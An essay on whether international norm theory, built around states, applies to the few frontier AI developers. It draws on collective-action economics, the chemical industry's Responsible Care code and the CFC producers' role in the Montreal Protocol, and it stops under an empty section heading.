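# Frontier AI Companies as the Targets of International Norms

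## Norms made by states for technology held by companies

An international norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for a given kind of actor, whether or not it is law. There are norms against using chemical weapons, keeping slaves and firing on army medics. Political scientists have worked out in some detail how norms arise and why governments come to follow them. They almost always write about governments, because governments held the weapons and made the laws.

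A few companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their managers decide what to build, with what safeguards, and when to release it. A government that wants more care in these decisions therefore has to influence a company, often a foreign one. Governments have begun to write norms for these companies, and some of the companies have begun to propose norms themselves. It is unclear how far a theory of state behaviour applies to companies, and whether having so few developers makes a norm easier to adopt or leaves it dependent on their commercial plans.

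### How a norm spreads among states

The usual starting point is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because the standard concerns what is appropriate, people disapprove of breaches and praise compliance, or don't notice compliance if the norm is old enough. Researchers can use these reactions to detect a norm before anyone's conduct has changed. For example, when the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain.

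Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a norm into three stages. It begins with norm entrepreneurs, the people or organisations that propose a standard and try to persuade others to accept it. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to promote the first Geneva Convention. Such people are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea, though they can be very calculating about means. They need a platform, such as a campaign group or an international organisation, and they usually need governments to take up their cause.

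If enough governments adopt a norm, it passes a tipping point and spreads quickly, in a "cascade". Socialisation then replaces persuasion. Governments, international organisations and campaigners praise the states that conform, and criticise and sometimes sanction those that do not. States conform because they want legitimacy and a sense of belonging, and because their leaders want others to think well of them. Legitimacy abroad also matters at home, since citizens judge a government partly by what other countries say about it. In the last stage, internalisation, conformity becomes a habit that hardly anyone debates. Professional training contributes much to this by teaching doctors, soldiers and economists what to value as well as what to do. Plenty of norms never get this far. Temperance, for example, never reached the tipping point, although many of the people who campaigned for it also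 campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage.

Drawing on the empirical studies of the time, Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them. Twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Every country that gave women the vote before 1930 did so under strong pressure from a domestic suffrage movement, but after that countries did so without such pressure. The campaign against land mines had the support of sixty states by May 1997, again about a third, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 states were in the treaty by that December. They offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip.

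"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" adds that some states matter more than others to a norm's success. It calls a state "critical" if the norm's practical goal is compromised without that state's support. A country that neither made nor used land mines could not be critical to banning them. France and Britain made them, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped set off the cascade, the rapid adoption of the norm by other states. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Support does not have to be unanimous. The land mine norm cascaded even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

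### What changes when companies hold the technology

Finnemore and Sikkink study norms "for the appropriate behavior of states". Companies appear mainly in a footnote, which credits the political scientist Paul Wapner with the point that environmental activists sometimes bypass governments and lobby polluters directly, as they did over McDonald's plastic clamshell boxes. Their definition of a norm can still cover companies, because "frontier developer" can be an identity with standards attached to it just as "liberal state" can. The mechanisms in their theory are harder to apply to companies.

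A threshold based on counting the states that adopt a norm is hard to apply to companies. If there are nine frontier developers, a third of them is three, and a pattern found among dozens of governments following one another over years is very weak evidence about how three boards of directors will behave. It is also unclear whether to count states or companies. A hundred and ninety governments could endorse a norm that developers must test models before release, far more than any threshold requires, yet testing might not change at any company unless a government with power over it acted or the company chose to follow the norm.

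The idea of the critical adopter applies better to companies, but which companies are critical depends on the norm. The land mine ban could work without the United States because a mine does its harm where it is laid, so each additional signatory spared some people from harm. But if a norm forbids publishing the parameters of a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, a single company that publishes them defeats the norm's purpose, so every company able to build such a model is critical. A norm that developers should publish safety reports depends much less on full participation, since each report has some value even if a rival publishes none. The life cycle does not explain how companies behave when each can spoil the result for the rest, which is a collective action problem.

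The theory's account of motives also needs adapting to companies. A government follows norms partly to keep the consent of its citizens. A company instead has customers, investors, employees and regulators, any of whom may or may not care about the norm. The theory's account of the professions probably transfers most easily, since researchers and engineers take their habits with them when they change employers.

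Writers on AI still mostly assume that international norms are directed at states. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes norm-setting institutions as forums that help states reach political agreement and that put normative pressure on states. On that model, the pressure reaches companies only indirectly, through states.

### Addressee and target

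The addressee of a norm, the party its drafters write for, has often differed from its target, the party whose conduct they want to change. The first Geneva Convention was a treaty among states, but military commanders were the ones who had to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and the Red Cross went on to help states teach the new rules to their soldiers. This worked as well as it did because an army takes orders from its government. An AI company has a much looser connection to its government, whose laws it obeys, and has even fewer obligations to foreign governments.

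The wording of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* also treats states and companies differently. World leaders adopted this framework for digital cooperation and AI governance on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future and, as Euronews (2024) reported, without a vote. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, compares two of its paragraphs in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). Member states commit in paragraph 23 to ensuring by 2030 that their legislation on digital technologies complies with international law, including human rights law, but in paragraph 25 they only "call on" technology companies and developers to respect human rights.

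The first of these paragraphs is addressed to states and targets companies at most indirectly, through whatever legislation follows. The second is both addressed to companies and aimed at them, but companies have promised nothing. The drafters used a softer verb there because the members of the United Nations can commit only themselves, so they could only make a request of companies.

### The routes by which a rule reaches a company

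A government that has accepted a norm can still turn it into law, and a company's home state, where it is based, has the most direct legal power to do so. According to the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, nor does it generally forbid this if they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction. So whether a home state acts on behalf of people in other countries is largely a political choice.

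A host state, where a foreign company sells its product, can attach conditions to the sale, and its leverage grows with the size of its market. If the market is large enough, a company may find it cheaper to follow the strict rules everywhere than to keep two versions of its product. Lawyers call this the Brussels Effect because European Union rules have often produced it. *International AI Institutions* treats such unilateral rule-making, together with export controls on AI chips, as a distinct approach to global governance that needs no new international body. However, a host state has trouble inspecting a laboratory on another continent and has little control over a model that the company never offers for sale there. Companies can also choose to operate in jurisdictions with looser rules. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) argues that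 the rules have to cross borders because most AI development is done by multinational firms, which can work across several jurisdictions.

The remaining route is the voluntary commitment, a promise by the company that no law or court enforces as such. It can cover conduct that no legislature has yet addressed, such as the tests a developer runs before it finishes a model, and the company can make or withdraw it quickly.

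The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the best-known attempt to give companies a standard of their own. John Ruggie, a scholar of international norms, drew them up, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They have three parts: a state duty to protect human rights, a corporate responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy for victims. The second part is unusual because, according to the UN commentary, it applies to every business wherever it operates, whether or not states are able or willing to meet their own obligations. Under the principles, a company should publish a human rights policy approved at its most senior level. It should also carry out due diligence, which means identifying the harm it may cause or contribute to, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting them to outsiders. It should make these assessments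 before major decisions, and the commentary gives a product launch as an example. An AI developer does something similar when it tests a model before release.

The Principles create no new obligations in international law, and the corporate responsibility is distinct from legal liability, which remains mainly a matter for national law. They have had influence through other organisations' standards. According to a UN Human Rights Council document, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, the ISO 26000 standard on social responsibility and the International Finance Corporation's lending framework have all incorporated the responsibility to respect human rights. This supports the idea that a norm can address companies directly, but it is more doubtful that this one would steer a frontier developer. Finnemore and Sikkink report the hypothesis that clear and specific norms work better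 than complex ones, and a standard that covers every business and virtually every human right gives little guidance on when a particular model is too dangerous to release.

### Rules that companies make

Companies also make rules, which others, including governments, often follow. Scholars call rule-making by non-state actors private authority when others accept it as legitimate. *Private Authority and International Affairs* (Cutler, Haufler and Porter, 1999) collects cases of it. Bond-rating agencies are a good example, because borrowers worldwide, including some governments, arrange their finances to meet criteria that a few private firms wrote. *The Emergence of Private Authority in Global Governance* (Hall and Biersteker, 2002) distinguishes the sources of such authority. A rating agency has market authority, a human rights organisation whose reports governments feel obliged to answer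 has moral authority, and a mafia that keeps order in a district has illicit authority.

Jessica Green's distinction in *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014) is probably more useful for AI, because it sorts private authority by where the power to make rules comes from. Authority is delegated when states hand a task to a private body. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for instance, states let accredited private auditors verify projects that earned emission credits. Authority is entrepreneurial when private actors write rules without a mandate and others adopt them. One example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for counting a company's emissions that an environmental research institute and a business association devised. In AI, a government-approved laboratory that tests models would have delegated authority, while a developer has entrepreneurial authority if it publishes its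 own safety policy and competitors copy it.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's governance triangle (2009) classifies regulatory schemes by who shares in running them. Its corners are states, companies and non-governmental organisations. The Forest Stewardship Council, in which environmental groups and timber businesses jointly set standards for wood, lies on the side between the company and non-governmental corners. Abbott and Snidal argued that a good scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity, and that no single type of actor has all four. Frontier developers have ample expertise and capacity, but they cannot judge their own products independently. This is the standard argument for a hybrid regime, in which governments and companies share the work of making or running the rules.

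Schemes can also shift between private and state control. Accountants' associations in ten countries created the International Accounting Standards Board, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards for financial reports. This success drew governments in. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2026) recounts that critics objected that nobody outside commerce had a seat, and that the organisation became a public-private hybrid with a monitoring board under state control.

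An international organisation with little power to command can give money, information or endorsement to a willing private body, which then tries to influence the target. Abbott, Snidal and their co-authors call this orchestration. The United Nations Environment Programme did this when it backed the Global Reporting Initiative, a private body whose sustainability reporting standards many large companies now use. Orchestration suits a target that the organisation cannot regulate, but it depends on finding an intermediary that the target will listen to.

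Private rule-making can still be harmful. In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun argues that the most influential AI companies shape the legal order around AI, including treaties, to protect their business interests and draw attention away from the harm they do. The text of a norm does not always show whether a company that helped write it was a sincere norm entrepreneur, like Dunant, or was choosing the mildest rule on offer.

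### How much power states have left

Chesterman makes the strongest claim about the shift from public to private hands. He argues that states still matter, but that their authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that ...". Private firms make the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly to build it and when to release it. They also make the decisions about compute, cloud services and deployment on which everything else depends. If that is right, all the necessary states could sign a treaty on frontier AI and it could still fail to reach the people who make these decisions.

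History partly supports the argument. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, compares AI with the internet, which began in 1969 as a project of the US Defense Department. Public agencies and universities designed the internet's foundations, so the companies that arrived in the 1990s built on a base that the state understood. Private laboratories built the foundations of today's AI with private capital, and industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024, by Stanford University's count. Governments have lost influence over the technology and, in Kim's view, can no longer see where it is going. Yet she does not conclude that they are helpless. Governments never owned genetically modified crops either, but they still decided what could enter the food supply and who had to prove that it was safe.

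Chesterman himself concedes that states can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs on firms. US export controls on advanced chips, for example, have shown that Washington can restrict access to the computing power that frontier models need. But US policy on using this power can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. By mid-2026, worries about cybersecurity had led the Trump administration to provide for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release, with a classified benchmarking process.

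Daugirdas goes further and denies that companies are displacing states at all. States are gatekeepers that admit private actors to global governance and can exclude them again. In 2021 the Chinese government cracked down on its digital platforms, which lost a trillion dollars of market value as a result. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, a leading American developer, a supply chain risk. An official said that Anthropic does not get to "make the rules", and the administration objected to limits the company had placed on the use of its AI.

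These examples establish that a home state can hurt a company badly. They do less to answer Chesterman, because a developer can release a model without a seat at the United Nations. The Anthropic case is also a problem for anyone who counts on home states to carry norms to companies, because there the company had set the limit and the government used its power against it. A home state's considerable power over developers therefore helps a norm only when its government wants what the norm requires.

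Which governments are concerned depends on where the developers are, and there are few leading developers. The leading American companies in 2026 are OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, along with Google (whose main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The leading Chinese companies include DeepSeek and Alibaba, in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI and Zhipu, in Beijing. Others can join them, as DeepSeek did. In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues described a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe, but Europe's best-known developer, Mistral AI of Paris, is not usually ranked among the leaders.

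Two home states, the United States and China, therefore have direct legal power over almost every major frontier AI company, which makes the number of states adopting a norm an odd measure of its reach. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that a hundred others were party to none. The G7 includes the United States but not China. Most of the hundred could join every initiative without subjecting any frontier developer to a new rule.

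## Why having few companies could help a norm or weaken it

Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a norm for them could be easier to establish than one for nearly two hundred states. But it could also last only as long as it suits each company's business. Each argument holds in some cases, depending on the industry and on what the norm demands.

### The case that it helps

People promoting a norm for developers have to win over everyone whose conduct could defeat it, and having few companies means there are few boards to persuade. A small group of competitors can also monitor one another, so a breach is likely to become known. The same companies will keep dealing with one another as new models come out, so each has a reason not to provoke the others. If all of this holds, the companies could keep to a norm without a court to enforce it.

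The best-known account of why group size matters is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If every member of a group enjoys a benefit whether or not they contributed to it, each is tempted to leave the work to others. As King and Lenox (2000) summarise his argument in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a large group needs sanctions to overcome this temptation, but in a small one a member may value the benefit enough to contribute more than its share. They suggest that DuPont was such a member of the chemical industry, because it depended so much on the industry's reputation that it gained by working to improve it even if others did nothing. They also report that tests of Olson's theory have had conflicting results.

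Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) works out how many members of a group have to cooperate before those who cooperate benefit. It considers choices between two options, such as joining an agreement or staying out, where each person does better by staying out whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all joined than if none did. Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest coalition whose members do better than if nobody had joined. Those who stay out gain even more, which the members may resent. In a group of ten, three willing members are enough to begin if k is three, but if k is ten, the agreement is worth signing only if everyone signs.

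The number of participants needed to make cooperation worthwhile, k, depends on what the group wants. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to share the cost, even if many others use it for free. If they want to limit the catch, the number of whalers who don't take part matters more, because enough of them can make everyone else's restraint pointless. In AI, publishing safety reports resembles building the lighthouse. Withholding dangerous models is more like limiting the catch, since companies that release such models could defeat the purpose of others' restraint.

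Schelling also distinguished between two problems. In the first, people are stuck in the worse of two stable arrangements, and once enough of them switch, nobody wants to switch back. In the second, each person gains by cheating even after everyone has switched, so the group needs enforcement or some way to make each person's choice conditional on the others'. Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point for states looks like the first problem, because governments conform with much less pressure after it. If safeguards on frontier models are an example of the second, there may be no tipping point, and companies could start dropping the safeguards even after all of them had adopted them.

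Companies can see only some of what other companies do. Schelling notes that some choices, such as resigning in protest, are visible, while others, such as fouling a public pond, may be impossible to trace to anyone. A model's release is public, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer ran the tests it promised or what models it has trained and kept for internal use.

### The case that it weakens the norm

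A sceptic can point out that each company's importance gives it the power to shape the norm's content around its commercial interest. If a norm can't work without a particular company, that company can ask for a weaker text, a later deadline or a subsidy in return for taking part. It can also withdraw from a voluntary commitment when its plans change, or support only those rules that fall mainly on its competitors.

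Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a company might welcome a rule that is expensive to follow. A company that cuts its prices to drive out competitors loses money while it waits for them to fail. If it can raise their costs instead, they produce less straight away, and it can charge more or sell more even if none of them leaves the market. Their examples include a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing, and an industry-wide wage agreement that raises costs more for small firms that rely on labour than for large ones that rely on machinery. The tactic is profitable if the price the company can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost, which is most likely when customers will keep buying at a higher price.

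A fixed cost for safety testing could work this way in AI, since a company with large revenues could easily afford it and a start-up might be unable to pay. The testing would still have some value. Salop and Scheffman allow that buyers can benefit even at a higher price if the measure makes them want the product more, as safety testing might do for an AI model.

A rule may last because it serves the interests of the companies it regulates. *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) concludes from environmental cases that regulation works best when it brings tangible benefits to those it regulates. It calls a situation "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler, if companies lobby for a rule and profit from it while the costs are spread thinly across many other people. Such rules tend to be stable. For instance, DuPont stood to gain more profitable chemical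 markets from international limits on CFCs, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In an "Olsonian" situation, the benefits are spread thinly, so the companies that would lose have more reason to fight the rule than anyone has to defend it.

*On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, an earlier conference paper by Oye and Maxwell (1993), describes the drawbacks of both situations. In the Stiglerian case, regulation creates a kind of cartel, which harms consumers and companies that would like to enter the market. In the Olsonian case, somebody has to buy off the powerful companies that would otherwise undermine the rules. A norm for AI developers could therefore be stable because of the same features that make it unfair to newcomers.

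Companies may also adopt a mild rule to prevent a strict one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1999) models consumers who find political action burdensome, and shows that companies can deter them from it by voluntarily restraining themselves. The public benefits from this restraint, though perhaps less than it would have from a law. A few companies can presumably agree on such a rule more easily than hundreds can.

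### An invented example

An invented example shows how both arguments can be true of the same industry. Five equal companies each decide whether to adopt a safeguard. Adopting it brings a company benefits worth 5, say from avoiding accidents and reassuring customers, and costs it 2. The safeguard also slows the company down, so it loses business worth 2 to each company that has not adopted it. An adopter therefore nets 3, minus 2 for every non-adopter, while a non-adopter gains 2 from every adopter.

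| Companies adopting | Each adopter gets | Each non-adopter gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | – |

If three of the five companies adopt the norm, each of the three loses 1 and would have been better off if nobody had adopted it. If four adopt it, each of the four gains 1, so Schelling's k is four. A campaigner who has persuaded only three companies therefore has a majority that can't last.

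If all five companies adopt the safeguard, each gets 3. If one of them then drops it, that company gets 2 from each of the other four, or 8 in total, which is 5 more than before. The gain from not adopting is always 5, however many of the others adopt. So if each company follows its own interest, none adopts, and all five get 0 instead of 3.

If customers, insurers or a host state impose a penalty of more than 5 on a company that doesn't adopt the safeguard, adopting becomes the better choice whatever the others do. Without a penalty, repeated dealings might be enough. A company that drops the safeguard gains 5 in the first year, but if the other four then drop it too, the company earns 0 in every later year instead of 3. After two such years it has lost 6, more than it gained. This works only if the others notice quickly and the company cares about the later years, which it may not if it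 expects its next model to give it a decisive lead.

The companies could also agree that nobody is bound until all five have signed. Each company then gets 3 with the agreement and 0 without it, so it has good reason to sign. But each can also block the agreement, and because its signature is worth 3 to each of the other four, or 12 in total, it can bargain for a share of that. If the agreement takes effect with four signatures, no single company can block it, but the fifth can stay out and get 8 while the other four get 1 each.

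Newcomers make the agreement harder to keep. If a sixth company enters without the safeguard, the five adopters' earnings fall from 3 to 1 each, which is still a gain. If two such companies enter, the adopters lose 1 each and would do better to drop the safeguard together. The incentive to hold out also grows, because an adopter can lose business to more rivals. A company earns 7 more by holding out than by adopting when there are six companies, and 9 more when there are seven, so the penalty has to grow too. With three companies, holding out earns only 1 more. With two, it earns 1 less, so both would adopt without outside pressure. On these figures, having few companies helps, but five companies already need a penalty or an agreement.

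Real companies are not equal. One with a long lead might lose little to its rivals and adopt alone, as Olson's argument suggests, while one trying to catch up may gain more by holding out. Companies also have to estimate the figures, and managers can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. A company that expects the safeguard to bring 1 rather than 5 loses by adopting even if everyone else adopts. The example also leaves out the damage that an accident at one developer could do to the others' reputations. Finally, it assumes that everyone can see who has adopted. If outsiders catch only half of the non-adopters, the penalty has to exceed 10 to have the same effect.

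### Testing a voluntary code in the chemical industry

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade body, created a voluntary code called Responsible Care to try to repair the companies' shared reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

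As King and Lenox describe it, every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which programmes to run and which specialists to employ, but set no emission levels. They required companies to keep reducing waste, but let each company decide how much and how. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which needed no outside verification. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

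King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the reports on toxic emissions that American plants file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data cover 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and scored each plant by comparing its emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business.

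Member companies tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to pollute more for their line of business. They also reduced their pollution more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, this difference in speed was no longer statistically significant, so they are more confident that membership did not help than that it did harm. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Without the figures for non-members, the association could have presented this fall as proof that its programme worked. Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

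King and Lenox think the members set out to protect the industry's reputation rather than the environment, and a trade association can protect a reputation by changing perceptions. A company with a poor record could join, look like the other members and do very little. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join to hide their records, and moral hazard when members shirk because nobody can observe what they do. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) treats both, along with free riding, as general obstacles to self-regulation.

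Later research supports the finding on pollution, though estimates of its size differ. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox's results depended on a few plants whose status had changed and on poor data about output. Their method allowed for the possibility that companies that chose to join were already different. They found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and some of their estimates showed a 7 to 9 per cent increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and puts the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants of non-members. The programme may have done more for safety. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership reduced accidents, though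 the size of the reduction varies widely with the method. This is plausible because an explosion costs a company much more than steady emissions do.

King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would fix the programme, and from 2005 members had to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. So checking may not be enough without consequences for those who fail. King's later summary, the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists impartial evaluation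 as a mark of an effective programme, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

American nuclear power companies belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that it involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, that regulation reduced competition between them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish offenders. The institute twice chose to show the commission its assessment of a member, and in one of these cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Because the industry had few companies, weak competition and a strong regulator, it is hard to say how much the small number of companies contributed to the institute's success.

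A code for frontier developers would be harder to evaluate than Responsible Care, which researchers could study by comparing members with more than a thousand companies that did not join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost all companies usually adopt a programme at the same time. Researchers then have to judge the programme without knowing what similar companies would have done on their own.

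### Five questions to ask of each case

Whether small numbers help or weaken a norm depends on conditions that differ between industries, and five questions bring most of them out.

1. How many companies had to comply? The relevant number is the smallest group that could make the norm work, which may be well below the number in the industry or equal to it.
2. Was compliance profitable? A company that gains from a norm needs little enforcement, but its support may last only as long as the profit, and the profit may come at the expense of competitors.
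3. Did the companies' home states back the norm? A home state can supply the penalty that competitors cannot legally impose on each other, or it can protect a company that refuses to comply.
4. Who checked? A company's report on itself is weaker evidence than an inspection by an informed outsider, and an inspection matters more if somebody acts on the result.
5. Could others enter the market? An agreement among all the existing companies can still fail if newcomers take business from those that keep to it.

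## CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol

A few chemical companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) opposed regulation for more than a decade, then helped make one of the most successful environmental treaties work. CFCs were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, plastic foam and the cleaning of electronic circuits. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. The treaty was addressed to states, but carrying it out required changes by the companies that made CFCs and the far larger number that used them.

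### The producers and what they stood to lose

The world produced 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985, or about a million tonnes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. About 30 per cent came from the United States, which had only five producers. The largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. The main European producers were Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies made them near large markets. A 1981 industry list published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) shows DuPont subsidiaries in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers and a number of smaller ones.

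According to Falkner in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, but this was only 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987. CFCs were probably an even smaller share of its profit, because its margins on them were below average. Hoechst got 0.5 per cent of its turnover from CFCs. Either company could give them up without endangering the rest of its business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little apart from AI, so a limit on their main product would threaten them far more.

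### From a promise to an about-turn

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It did not specify what measurement would trigger the promise, or name anyone outside the company to judge the evidence. It also asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, which the industry helped pay for, and warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs. A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, quotes a trade magazine of July 1975 in which the company's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". Greenpeace was campaigning against DuPont, but the company's own requests for delay also show that it hardly expected to have to keep its promise soon.

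Customers began to abandon CFCs before regulators acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them in its aerosols, and other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, but European governments did not follow, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market because their country acted alone. Aerosol makers in the European Community bought 176,914 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1976 and still bought 136,552 tonnes in 1979, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985). American producers were left with too much capacity, and for more than ten years they could not raise their prices faster than inflation.

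In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the controls to other uses and eventually ban CFCs. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, in which producers and users lobbied against the plan. The pressure soon eased, as new National Academy of Sciences reports lowered the estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent and the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for more regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had already identified several that might work, but they cost more, and customers would not buy them while CFCs remained legal.

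British scientists reported in 1985 that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and researchers disagreed about its cause, but it alarmed the public. In June 1986 two DuPont employees, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to model what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and the director of the Alliance had also come to believe that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

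That September the Alliance came out in favour of limits, and DuPont followed. In its position statement, DuPont maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but said it would be prudent to limit them worldwide because scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might not be able to for decades. It asked for an international protocol, arguing that only cooperation among countries would be effective. It also disclosed that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if somebody provided the incentives. Now that the industry had acknowledged that replacing CFCs was feasible, the EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont wanted twenty to thirty.

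Some American officials doubted that anyone would follow the United States. In comments on the EPA's plans, they noted that the aerosol ban had not persuaded Europe to give up CFC propellants, and warned that acting alone again could seriously harm American industry (Reagan Library, 2024). The Europeans did resist. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that the European Community's position rested largely on self-serving data from ICI, Atochem and Hoechst. According to Benedick (2005), these companies mainly wanted to keep their market dominance. European producers also suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, provided it left room for growth.

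Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required developed countries to cut their consumption of five CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the century. DuPont supported it, partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law.

On 22 February 1988 three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, challenged DuPont to keep its promise from the 1970s. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had convened, reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

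DuPont now argued that the treaty was too weak. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company's own analysis suggested that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if countries made the cuts in five years instead of ten. DuPont denied that the senators' letter had influenced it. When its officials visited several senators to explain the new policy, they did not visit Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

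DuPont later planned to stop producing CFCs for the American market in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year. Car makers had lobbied for more time because 140 million cars on American roads had air conditioning that needed CFCs.

### How the treaty dealt with holdouts and newcomers

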